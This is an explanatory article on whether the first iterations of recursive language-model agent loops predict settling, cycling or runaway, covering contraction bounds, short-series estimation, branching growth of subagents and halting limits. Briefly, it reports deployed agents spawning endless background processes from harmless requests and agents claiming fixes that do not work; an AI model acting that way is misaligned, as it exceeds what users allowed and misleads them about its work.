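# Can the first iterations of a recursive AI agent loop show whether it will settle or run away?

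## What is a recursive agent loop, and what counts as settling or running away?

In a recursive agent loop, a language model's output, along with the results of any tools it called, becomes its next input. Coding assistants, research agents and programs that revise a draft over several rounds all work this way. The model stays the same between iterations while its input changes. Some loops soon stop changing, some keep changing without a clear direction, and some keep adding work and cost until a person or a preset limit stops them. Developers want to know early which kind they have, because every further iteration costs money and a loop stopped too soon may have been about to succeed.

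In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) built a simple recursive agent loop by giving a small language model two roles. The writer answers a question from a few retrieved passages, the critic comments on the answer, and the writer revises it. One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera (the reference answer is no). The first draft was 16 words long. The second was 82 words, and its meaning had shifted noticeably. The third was 110 words but meant nearly the same as the second.

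| Iteration | Words | Step distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | none yet | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

A separate model call judges quality and gives a score between 0 and 1. The step distance compares the embeddings of two consecutive drafts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. Shrivastava's embedding model turns each draft into 384 numbers. If the two lists are treated as arrows, the step distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2.

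Shrivastava's rule stops the loop once the step distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row, which happened at the fourth iteration. The text still grew by almost half between the third and fourth drafts, so the loop had settled in meaning but not in length. Any claim that a loop has settled therefore needs to include a quantity and a tolerance.

### What goes round the loop

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the loop as

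a(t+1) = F(a(t)).

Here a(t) is the state after t iterations and F is everything that happens in one pass. In the simplest loop, F puts the current text into a fixed prompt ("rewrite the following") and calls the model once. In a writer-critic loop, F is a chain of model calls, and the state must include both the draft and the critic's latest comments.

A working agent carries much more state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. When the model calls a tool, such as a command that lists files, the agent runs it and appends the output to the prompt, so each new prompt contains the whole of the old one plus the new output. The agent also edits files on the user's machine. Those files are part of the state even when their contents are not in the prompt, because the next command may read them or fail on them.

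A model can read only so much at once, so the prompt cannot grow forever. Past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, does the same, and Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. This makes it harder to forecast from the first iterations, because later ones may run without instructions that the early ones had.

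How new output enters the state is a design choice separate from the model. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) distinguishes loops that append each output to the history, loops that replace the old text with the new, and dialogs that append each output under a speaker's label. The same model can behave quite differently in each.

Chance also affects the loop, because a model normally samples its words at random from the likely ones. F therefore gives a range of possible next states rather than one. Kaplanski ran pairs of 30-step loops from the same prompt, with no disturbance, and sorted the endings into groups of similar texts. In the main append setting, about 35% of the pairs ended in different groups. For each of these pairs, a forecast of the ending group based only on the starting prompt must be wrong for at least one loop.

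Sources also define "turn" differently. Anthropic uses it for one pass through the loop, or one iteration. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

### Three ways to settle

A loop can settle on one fixed output. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times. With the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, the model returned every abstract unchanged at some point, after 2.6 iterations on average. At the default temperature, it did so for 47 of the 50. Only 28 abstracts were unchanged by the tenth revision, so the other 19 had been returned unchanged at least once but changed again in that revision.

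Exact repetition is a strict test for prose, because a model can keep shifting commas indefinitely. Wu and colleagues therefore also count an abstract as settled if it stays in a stable range, meaning that two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and change the word count by less than 3%. They measure the change in text by edit distance, which is the number of character changes needed to turn one version into the other, as a share of the length. All 50 abstracts met this test at both temperatures. Shrivastava's cypress answer would have failed it, because it grew 47% longer on the step that completed its halt.

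Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The outputs tended to fall into a short cycle, alternating between two forms. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate filibuster called it a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" in round 7, a "protection" against "overpowering the minority" in round 8, and a "safeguard" against "dominating" again in round 9. A monitor that counts changed characters between consecutive drafts would register steady change and miss the cycle. To detect it, the monitor has to compare each draft with the one two rounds back. A monitor that uses embeddings would probably indicate that the loop had stopped changing, because the two forms mean the same thing.

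An attractor is an output, cycle or region that a loop moves toward from many starting points. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Researchers who apply it to language models are describing what they observe in the outputs, which does not prove that the loop will stay there.

### Three ways to run away

**The meaning drifts.** Tacheny gave a small model a sentence about music and told it, at each of 50 iterations, to summarize the current text and then negate its main idea. On a similarity scale that runs up to 1, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls this regime exploratory. The model was following its instructions, so nothing had gone wrong, but the same trajectory would count as running away if an agent were supposed to be fixing a bug.

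**The same actions repeat without progress.** *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, measures this with a Loop Ratio. It defines a cycle as a stretch of actions that returns the environment to exactly the state it started from, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle counts as a loop only when the agent immediately repeats it, and the Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that fall in these repeats. An agent that walks into a wall four times in a row during a ten-action run has a Loop Ratio of 30%, because the first bump is not a repeat.

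The share of actions that were repeats varies widely by model. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice, it was 63.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Such blatant repetition seems to be mostly a weakness of smaller models, at least in simple games.

**Cost or the number of tasks grows.** *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or further agents with no effective bound. Their scanner searched the code of 6,549 agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as its output included another web search request, and added every exchange to the history. The loop could end if an output included no such request,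 but Hou and colleagues do not count that as a bound.

Growth is faster where agents can create other agents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent can spawn subagents just as its parent can, and a default depth limit of 3 keeps the tree finite. If every agent split its work five ways, three levels would contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents, and a fourth would add 625. A system can also run away without agents multiplying. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) records deployed agents that responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

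### Settling, terminating and succeeding

An agent that calls a broken tool, reads the error message, and repeats the same call indefinitely has settled by any measure of change in its output, but its cost runs away. If each failed attempt is added to the history, the prompt grows too. If every pass adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and that providers bill for), the hundredth pass sends 50,000 tokens, and the hundred passes together send about 2.5 million. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length, but Codex can reuse earlier computation to keep the larger expense, running the model, roughly proportional to length.

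Terminating means only that the loop has handed back control. Codex terminates when the model sends a message with no tool request, so a message that merely announces a fix ends the loop even if the fix doesn't work. A hard cap on iterations ends a loop regardless of content. Shrivastava proves that the writer-critic loop always halts within its cap, whatever the drafts contain, but does not prove that it settles. An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision is a contraction, a step that brings any two states closer together and so forces the loop toward a single fixed output. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has established this property for a language model's revisions.

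An agent loop can succeed at its task without settling. Anthropic illustrates its loop with a request to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the result. No two turns resemble each other, so a step-distance monitor would have found no sign of convergence, even though the run went as it should. A two-turn limit would have stopped the run just before the edit.

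Conversely, a loop can settle on a wrong answer. Kaplanski, who measures stability rather than truth, writes that "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination."

### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

The most ambitious forecast uses the first few iterations, such as three drafts, to predict whether a loop will settle, cycle or drift, and where. Tacheny lists detecting convergence or divergence "from early iterations" among the things the geometric measures make possible. But the experiments behind that remark classify trajectories using all 50 iterations, which is easier than predicting the outcome from the first few.

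A second forecast can start at any point and predicts only whether trouble is about to begin. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that get stuck while reasoning through a hard problem. This is a smaller loop, inside a single long answer, where each sentence joins the text from which the model produces the next. The sentences start to return to the same ideas while the wording still varies, and word-for-word repetition follows. An alarm based on that pattern checks the most recent text. It may go off after hundreds of sentences, the first of which were ordinary, so its success would tell us little about what the opening iterations reveal.

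The third forecast uses a prefix, the part of a run seen so far, to predict whether the agent will succeed or fail at the task. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries this on agents that play a text-based crafting game or shop in a simulated store. The environment determines whether the agent bought the right item, and the agent's behavior may look equally calm either way. Some tasks are hard and most attempts at them fail, so this kind of forecast can also be right for a reason unrelated to the loop.

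### How to score a forecast

Suppose 20 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor flags 15 of those 20 along with 8 of the 80 that would succeed. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good runs it flags, is 8/80, or 10%. If a flag halts the run, those 8 are false stops, and they make up about a third of the 23 halted runs even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%.

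Ruan and colleagues use "recall" differently, to mean the share of eventually successful runs that the monitor allows to continue. In the example, that is 72/80, or 90%. They also point out that the losses from repeated checks add up. If two checks each allow 98% of the successful runs to continue, the pair allows 98% when both stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones.

All these rates depend on the threshold at which the monitor flags a run. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the failing run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

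When AUROC is computed on pairs that mix attempts at different tasks, a predictor can score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and uses each task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as the risk score for every attempt at it. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. It gets one pair backwards, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task, which count half. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.900.

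Among runs of the same task by the same model, every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500, which is chance. The predictor only separates harder tasks from easier ones. That may help someone decide which tasks to spend a budget on, but it gives no reason to halt one run of a task and let another continue.

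## What could the first few steps reveal in principle?

In the best case, a single step is enough to forecast where a loop will end. This requires F, the rule that turns one state into the next, to be a contraction. That means there is a number q below 1 such that, for any two states, the distance between their successors is at most q times the distance between the states themselves. The contraction mapping theorem, which the mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922, guarantees that such a loop has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every start. (The set of possible states must also have no gaps, so that the point the loop approaches is itself a possible state.)

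Because the factor q applies to every pair of states, including consecutive ones, each step is at most q times as long as the one before. If the last step had length c, the remaining steps have lengths of at most qc, q²c, q³c and so on. The remaining path is therefore at most qc/(1 − q) long, and the fixed point can be no further away than that. Lecture notes from the University of Linz give this bound and another that needs only the first step. After k iterations, the distance left is at most q^k/(1 − q) times the length of the first step. If q is 0.5 and the first step is 0.40, the loop started at most 0.80 from the fixed point and will be within 0.0008 of it after ten iterations.

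For example, a loop that halves a number and adds 1 goes from 1.2 to 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9. The steps are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, each half the one before, so q = 0.5 and the bound places the fixed point at most 0.10 from 1.9. The fixed point is 2, which is exactly 0.10 away.

Now suppose that the steps are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.324. Each is nine-tenths of the one before, which suggests q = 0.9, so the bound is nine times the last step, or about 2.9. Both loops started with the same step and both are slowing down, but the second may have almost 30 times as far to go. To get within 0.01 of the end, the first needs at most four more iterations and the second may need 54.

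The bound is very sensitive to q when q is close to 1. It multiplies the last step by 9 at q = 0.9, by 19 at 0.95 and by 99 at 0.99. At q = 1 there is no guarantee. *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, illustrates this with two rules that preserve all distances. Adding 1 to a number has no fixed point, while leaving the number unchanged makes every number a fixed point.

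### Where q comes from

In both examples, I calculated q by dividing the size of one step by the size of the previous one. This is not enough for a guarantee.

The observed ratio is only a lower bound on q, because q has to cover every pair of states and not just the ones the loop has visited. Steps of 0.40, 0.20, 0.133 and 0.10 also begin with a halving, but they follow the pattern 0.40 divided by the step number. These steps shrink toward zero, yet their sum grows without limit. A loop with these steps travels about 3.0 in its first thousand iterations and 5.8 in its first million.

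A forecast is more reliable when q follows from how the loop is built. *GraphHCA* (2026), a method for working out which of an agent's actions deserve credit for the result, has a loop of this kind. It gives every state in a graph of past runs a number, fixed at 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each pass replaces the number at every other state with a weighted average of the numbers at the states that can follow, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. Averaging cannot increase the largest error and the discount shrinks it, so we know before the first pass that q is at most the discount factor, even if the graph contains cycles. However, this loop only does arithmetic on a table, without a language model writing anything.

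*S-AI-Recursive* (2026) distinguishes proved values of q from measured ones. Its maze solver has a proved q, again a discount factor, while its Sudoku solver has only a measured one, with a median of about 0.95 along the solver's trajectories. At that value the distance left could be 19 times the last step, and because 0.95 is a median, some cases may be worse. A better reason to expect the Sudoku loop to settle is that it works on a finite set of candidate digits and moves through them in one direction only. If each pass can cross candidates out but never restore them, the passes must eventually stop changing anything, whatever q is. The same is true of an agent that can only tick items off a fixed list, but not of one that can add items.

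Some neural networks loop internally, passing a list of numbers through the same layers many times before producing an answer. Here the distance between states is well defined, and a designer can control q to some extent. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of this kind on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. They prove that one pass is a contraction if the weight on the previous state, multiplied by the most that the layers can stretch a difference between states, is below 1. Training does not guarantee that this product stays below 1, and for some inputs the state kept oscillating within a small region. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves a similar result for looped language models, showing that the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a constant factor per pass. This result also depends on an assumption about the network, and the loop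 must start inside the region that the assumption covers.

Movahedi and colleagues stop the oscillation by moving only part of the way to each proposed state. Suppose a deviation of 1 from the fixed point becomes −1.1, then 1.21, growing at each step. Moving halfway changes the multiplier from −1.1 to −0.05, so the loop settles almost at once at the same fixed point. A loop that rewrites text has no obvious equivalent, because two drafts have no halfway point.

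### Why nobody has a q for text

For loops that pass text through a language model, nobody has proved that q is below 1, which is why Shrivastava withdrew the contraction claim. Tacheny argues that nobody can verify a limit on how much one iteration stretches distances in a loop driven by prompts, because the model is a black box and the state is a text. The embedding is only a projection of that text, so two drafts can have nearly the same embedding and still differ in a detail that makes their next iterations diverge.

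Measuring the distance between texts is also a problem. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) notes that the usual mathematical measures of length do not apply to discrete words, and uses edit distance instead. In one test, a looped language model at first gave poorly differentiated answers to two similar requests, one about physics and one about finance. With more internal iterations, the answers grew apart and the measured stretching increased. A capable model should do this with similar requests that mean different things. But if its answers became the next inputs of an outer loop, the same ability would work against contraction.

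Proofs of convergence exist for text loops, but they depend heavily on their assumptions. *RCBSF* (2026) describes a system in which language models revise legal contracts, and uses Banach's theorem to prove that the revisions converge. The proof treats each revision as a step downhill on a smooth, bowl-shaped surface of legal risk. A bowl has a single lowest point, and small enough steps downhill will approach it. The proof assumes, but does not show, that contract texts have such a surface.

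Shrivastava's measurements suggest that at least one text loop is not a contraction in embedding space. In a contraction, every step must be shorter than the one before until the loop stops moving. Across the 60 test questions, the steps shrank on average, but they shrank every time in only about 5% of the trajectories. Random sampling and the critic's comments may each explain much of this. The comments influence the next draft but do not appear in the embedding of the current one.

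### Cosine distance is not a true distance

These studies usually measure the size of each step by cosine distance, and the bound does not directly apply to that measure. The bound relies on the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, which cosine distance breaks. For three arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the last are 0.293 each, or 0.586 in total.

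The repair is simple if all embeddings have length 1, as Shrivastava's do. The straight-line distance between two such arrows is the square root of twice their cosine distance. In the cypress example from the previous section, this changes the forecast:

| Step | Cosine distance | Ratio to previous | Straight-line distance | Ratio to previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 to 2 | 0.144 | | 0.537 | |
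| Draft 2 to 3 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.232 | 0.43 |
| Draft 3 to 4 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.118 | 0.51 |

With the raw cosine distances, q appears to be 0.26 and the bound on the remaining distance is 0.0025. With the straight-line distances, q appears to be 0.51 and the bound is 0.12, which converts to a cosine distance of 0.0075. The first bound is therefore too small by a factor of three. Even the corrected bound is only an extrapolation, because it takes q from two ratios that are still rising.

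The conversion also means a forecast is useful only if its bound is below 2, because two arrows of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The bound of 2.9 in the example with q = 0.9 would therefore rule out nothing.

### Adding noise

Sampling makes each iteration partly random, so a real loop's steps need not shrink to zero. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of GPT-5.5's edits at the default temperature. In the fit, edits level off at 0.7% of the text, and the part above that level shrinks to about 40% of its previous size with each revision. The fit is close, but it uses averages over 50 abstracts and data from all ten revisions. They do not treat the fit as proof of a contraction, and list estimating one as future work.

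The simplest model of a loop with noise tracks one number x, such as a draft's length or its distance from the original:

x(t+1) = l + s(x(t) − l) + noise.

Here l is the level around which the loop hovers, and s is the multiplier by which a deviation from that level shrinks or grows in one iteration. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model. If s is between −1 and 1, the loop stays in a range around l with a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − s²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That is about 1.2σ for s = 0.5, 2.3σ for s = 0.9 and 7.1σ for s = 0.99. If s = 1, nothing pulls the loop toward any level, and it wanders ever further. If s is above 1, deviations compound.

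A multiplier of 0.9 and one of 1 therefore lead to very different outcomes, but the first iterations look much the same. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) calculates the worst-case total error for agents that repeatedly update their beliefs in response to each other, with a small error δ in each round. If the multiplier λ is below 1, the total after t rounds is δ(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ), which never exceeds δ/(1 − λ). If λ is 1, the total is δt, which grows without limit. With an error of 0.01 per round, the totals are as follows.

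| Rounds | Multiplier 0.9 | Multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The two differ by only 0.003 after three rounds, which is less than a third of the error in a single round, but by a factor of ten after a hundred rounds.

### How well can one short run pin down the multiplier?

The usual way to estimate s is to plot each value against the one before it, fit a straight line, and take its slope. The squared standard error of a fitted slope is the noise variance, σ², divided by the product of the number of points and the variance of x. Since the variance of x is σ²/(1 − s²), σ² cancels, and the standard error of s after n steps is roughly √((1 − s²)/n).

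For s = 0.9 and ten steps, the standard error is √(0.19/10), or about 0.14. Two standard errors either side of s gives a range of 0.62 to 1.18, which includes loops that settle quickly, wander or explode. A run needs about 4(1 + s)/(1 − s) steps before 1 is two standard errors away from s. That is 12 steps for a multiplier of 0.5, 76 for 0.9 and almost 800 for 0.99. These figures are rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation and becomes unreliable when s is near 1.

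In *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015) simulated series of 10 to 100 points with known multipliers and compared several ways of estimating them. With ten points and a true multiplier of 0.9, the ordinary straight-line fit gave an unstable estimate, above 1 or below −1, in 15.1% of cases. A monitor that stopped a loop whenever it got such an estimate would stop about one in seven of these loops, even though they were going to stay in range. With ten points, no method had an 80% chance of distinguishing any positive multiplier they tried from zero. Ten points are therefore often too few to show that a loop's state depends on its previous state at all, let alone how close the multiplier is to 1.

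A loop that starts far from its level gives more information, because the pull is then large compared with the noise. If s is 0.5 and the loop starts ten noise standard deviations from l, the standard error after ten steps falls from 0.27 to about 0.10. The same start hardly helps at s = 0.9, where the error stays near 0.16. In ten steps that loop covers only about two-thirds of the distance to l, so l must still be estimated by extrapolation, and a slow approach to a distant level looks much like a steady drift that never levels off. At s = 0.9, the loop would have to start about 50 noise standard deviations away to bring the error down to 0.03.

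### Short runs look too stable

The estimated multiplier is also too low on average, by about (1 + 3s)/n, when the level l has to be estimated from the same few points. For s = 0.9 and ten steps, the shortfall is about 0.37, so the average estimate is about 0.53.

This happens because the center of a short run is calculated from the run's own values. Whatever path the loop has taken, some values are above their average and some below. The run then appears to be returning to a level, even if that level is just the middle of where it has been.

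| True multiplier | Standard error after 10 steps | Average estimate after 10 steps | Steps needed to tell it from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 796 |

The average estimates for 0.9 and 0.99 are almost the same, although a disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade in the 0.99 loop. If the estimates were accurate, both loops would settle within a few iterations.

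The bias can be worse with fewer points or a cruder method. Krone and colleagues cite earlier simulations with six points and a true multiplier of 0.9, in which a widely used estimator gave an average of 0.17, a bias of −0.73. Standard advice for that estimator is to collect at least 50 points, and Krone and colleagues recommend windows of at least 50 for tracking whether a multiplier changes over time. *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data*, a study of repeated psychological measurements, reports a consistent negative bias even in simulated series of 100 observations.

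This affects how to read claims that language models are stable over a conversation. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage over eight turns while the instructions increasingly conflicted with the original ones. At each turn they measured the divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. They then fitted a line to predict how much the divergence would change, given its current value. They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force that pulls the conversation back toward an equilibrium, and all six slopes they report are negative.

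Here s = 1 + b, so a negative slope b only means that the multiplier s is below 1. Stability also requires s to be above −1, and therefore b to be above −2. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the original goal, b was −2.444, which gives s = −1.444. If that estimate were correct, a deviation of 1 would become −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0, and the reminders would have made the conversation unstable. The measured divergence stayed within a range, so the estimate is probably poor. It is based on only seven changes across eight turns, and the reminders came partway through, so the same rule did not apply at every turn.

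A negative slope is also weak evidence of a restoring force, because by the bias formula even a loop that wanders with no pull would show an average slope of about −0.6 over seven changes. Four of the six reported slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25, close to the −1 expected if each turn's divergence were independent of the last. Such independence would support the claim that drift does not build up, at least over eight turns. It would also mean that the first turn's divergence is little help in predicting the eighth's, beyond indicating the general level.

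### Why many runs help

Pooling runs of the same loop reduces the random error. With 20 runs of ten steps each, the standard error for s = 0.9 falls from 0.14 to 0.03, which puts 0.9 more than three standard errors below 1. Starting the runs from widely different places also helps, because the fit can then show whether they converge. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* to fit attractors to 100 chains for each model and task.

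If all runs share one level, pooling them also removes nearly all the bias, since every run helps to locate that level. Pooling helps much less if each run has its own level, because the fit must then estimate each one from only ten points, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove the resulting bias. Forcing runs with different levels to share one creates the opposite error. The lasting differences between runs then look like slow decay, which pushes the estimated multiplier toward 1. This could happen to a developer who pools repairs of a one-line bug with rewrites of a whole program.

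Pooling also means that the forecast can come mostly from earlier runs. Suppose that those runs have established l and s = 0.5. Only 3% of the current deviation will remain after five more iterations, so the best forecast is close to l whatever the new run has done so far. Its first iterations are useful mainly for checking that it behaves like the earlier runs. With s = 0.99, 95% of the deviation will remain after five iterations, so the current position is highly informative about the near future. But when s is this close to 1, a single run cannot show whether the loop will ever return to l.

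All of this assumes that deviations follow a linear rule with a constant multiplier. Some nonlinear rules produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until the trajectories have nothing in common, so no amount of pooling would make the exact path of a new run predictable.

### When tasks create tasks

When the danger is a growing number of tasks, a different model is needed, such as a branching process, in which each task starts a random number of further tasks, m on average, independently of the others. One initial task leads on average to m children, m² grandchildren, m³ great-grandchildren and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first task, is 1/(1 − m), which is 2 tasks for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. If m is above 1, the expected total is infinite and growth can continue without limit.

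Suppose that a first task starts three others, and those three start two more in total. Four tasks have had the chance to create children and have created five, so the estimate of m is 5/4 = 1.25, which is above 1 and suggests a runaway. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate, its variance equals its mean, and the standard error is √(1.25/4), or about 0.56. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from roughly 0.1 to 2.4. At the lower end, the process would almost always end after one or two tasks, and at the upper end it would more than double with each generation on average.

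An estimated mean of m = 1.25 children per task is two standard errors above 1 only once about 80 tasks have finished creating children. A process whose true m is 1.25 needs 14 generations to produce that many on average. By then the forecast is much less useful, because the loop has already used a good part of the resources the forecast was meant to save.

Even knowing m exactly would not be enough to predict a particular run. With m = 1.25 and Poisson counts, 63% of runs eventually die out, including the 29% in which the first task starts no others, and the remaining 37% grow without limit. With m = 0.9, every run ends, but the total number of tasks has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Most of these runs stay small, but a few grow large enough to look like a runaway for a long time.

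Strong growth is much easier to recognize. If every task splits into five, the first two generations contain 30 new tasks from six parents, and the estimated growth factor of 5 is more than four standard errors above 1. The early iterations can therefore reveal fivefold growth, but not growth by a factor of 1.25.

The value of m may also change between generations. Subtasks are often smaller than their parent tasks, so later generations may split less, and the first two would then overstate the risk of runaway growth. A shared fault, such as a broken tool, could also make every task start a retry at the same time, which violates the assumption that tasks are independent. A depth limit like the one in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* sets m to zero at a chosen generation. If the number of children per task is also capped, a developer can calculate the largest possible number of tasks before the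 first iteration runs.

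## When do early steps give no reliable warning?

More runs and longer records help when an estimate is noisy, but they help much less when the first steps lack the information a forecast needs. The first steps may lack it because the loop can carry out any computation, because tiny differences between runs grow, because the loop's own conditions change as it runs, or because something outside the loop disturbs it.

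### No procedure can decide every case

Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses the procedure to check whether P halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. So when D is given its own text, it runs forever if the procedure's answer is that D halts, and it halts if the answer is that D runs forever. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

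Watching for longer does not solve this problem. If we could calculate, for each program, a number of steps after which its outcome is clear, we could determine that outcome by running the program for that many steps, but D rules out such a procedure.

The result applies to agents with unlimited memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic model reading a bounded stretch of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Adding external memory removes that limit. In Schuurmans's loop, each iteration fetches a prompt from memory and passes it to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. The loop then uses simple pattern matching to find instructions such as "set this variable to 1" in the output, and carries them out in memory. With 15 such prompts, it simulates a universal Turing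 machine, a simple computer that can run any program. A table of 30 entries contains the whole rule for one iteration. Even with the full table, no general method can determine which inputs will make the loop halt.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini did without the outside pattern matching. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro in a loop that reads a short window at the front of a long text, adds the model's output to the end, and moves the window forward by one symbol. With a single system prompt, the model correctly applies each of 2,027 rules, which together simulate the same universal machine. The loop must sometimes add two symbols in a step, because if it could add only one, the unread text would never grow and the loop would have only the memory it started with.

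### A finite loop can still take too long

An agent with a finite context and no outside memory has only finitely many states. If its decoding is also deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. For example, with two possible tokens and a context that holds one to three of them, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, so the agent must return to an earlier text within 14 steps.

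For a real model, the counting argument proves that a repeat will come but gives no useful estimate of when. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible one-token transitions in GPT-3 at about 10^9632. Dividing by a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens leaves about 10^9628 states. If each state led to another picked at random, the first repeat would typically take about 10^4814 steps, the square root of that number. Actual text loops can repeat far sooner, as in the two-round paraphrase cycles that Wang and colleagues found.

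With random sampling, the loop becomes a finite Markov chain, in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has a single stationary distribution. In the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares do not depend on the prompt. They also bound how quickly the chain gets there. Let K be the length of the context and ε the smallest probability of getting from any full context to any other in K steps. After n steps, the probability of being in a given state differs from its long-run share by at most

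(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. Because the probabilities of all the full contexts add up to 1, the smallest of them cannot exceed one divided by their number. For GPT-3 that makes ε at most about 10^−9628, and the bound stays close to 1 for any number of steps that anyone could run.

Zekri and colleagues measured the convergence directly in a toy model that reads three binary digits at a time. It took about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the model had not converged after a million steps. At high temperature, the first steps soon stop being useful for predicting the model's position, although the long-run share of time it spends in each state remains a good forecast. At low temperature, theLLM's starting point helps predict its position for a very long time but is little help in estimating those long-run shares.

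Sampling can also guarantee that a loop eventually halts, even if it takes a very long time. If every state has at least a probability p of producing a stop signal, the loop will stop with probability 1, after at most 1/p iterations on average. If p is one in a million, that average could be as high as a million iterations.

These results still allow useful forecasts. The halting theorem rules out a procedure that always answers and is always right, but a monitor can abstain or sometimes be wrong. In some cases the answer is certain, since a deterministic loop whose complete state recurs will never halt. Hou and colleagues built a scanner that found real infinite loops in agent code, although no scanner could find them all.

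With a hard cap, the question also becomes whether the loop will finish within, say, 100 iterations, which anyone can answer by running it. In the worst case, no other method is much faster. But Schuurmans designed those prompts to turn a model into a general-purpose computer, and there is no reason to assume that a loop for fixing bugs is as hard to predict. Experiments are needed to find out how predictable ordinary loops are.

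### When small differences grow

Chaos limits forecasts even when the rule is simple and fully known. The standard measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny difference δ between two states grows:

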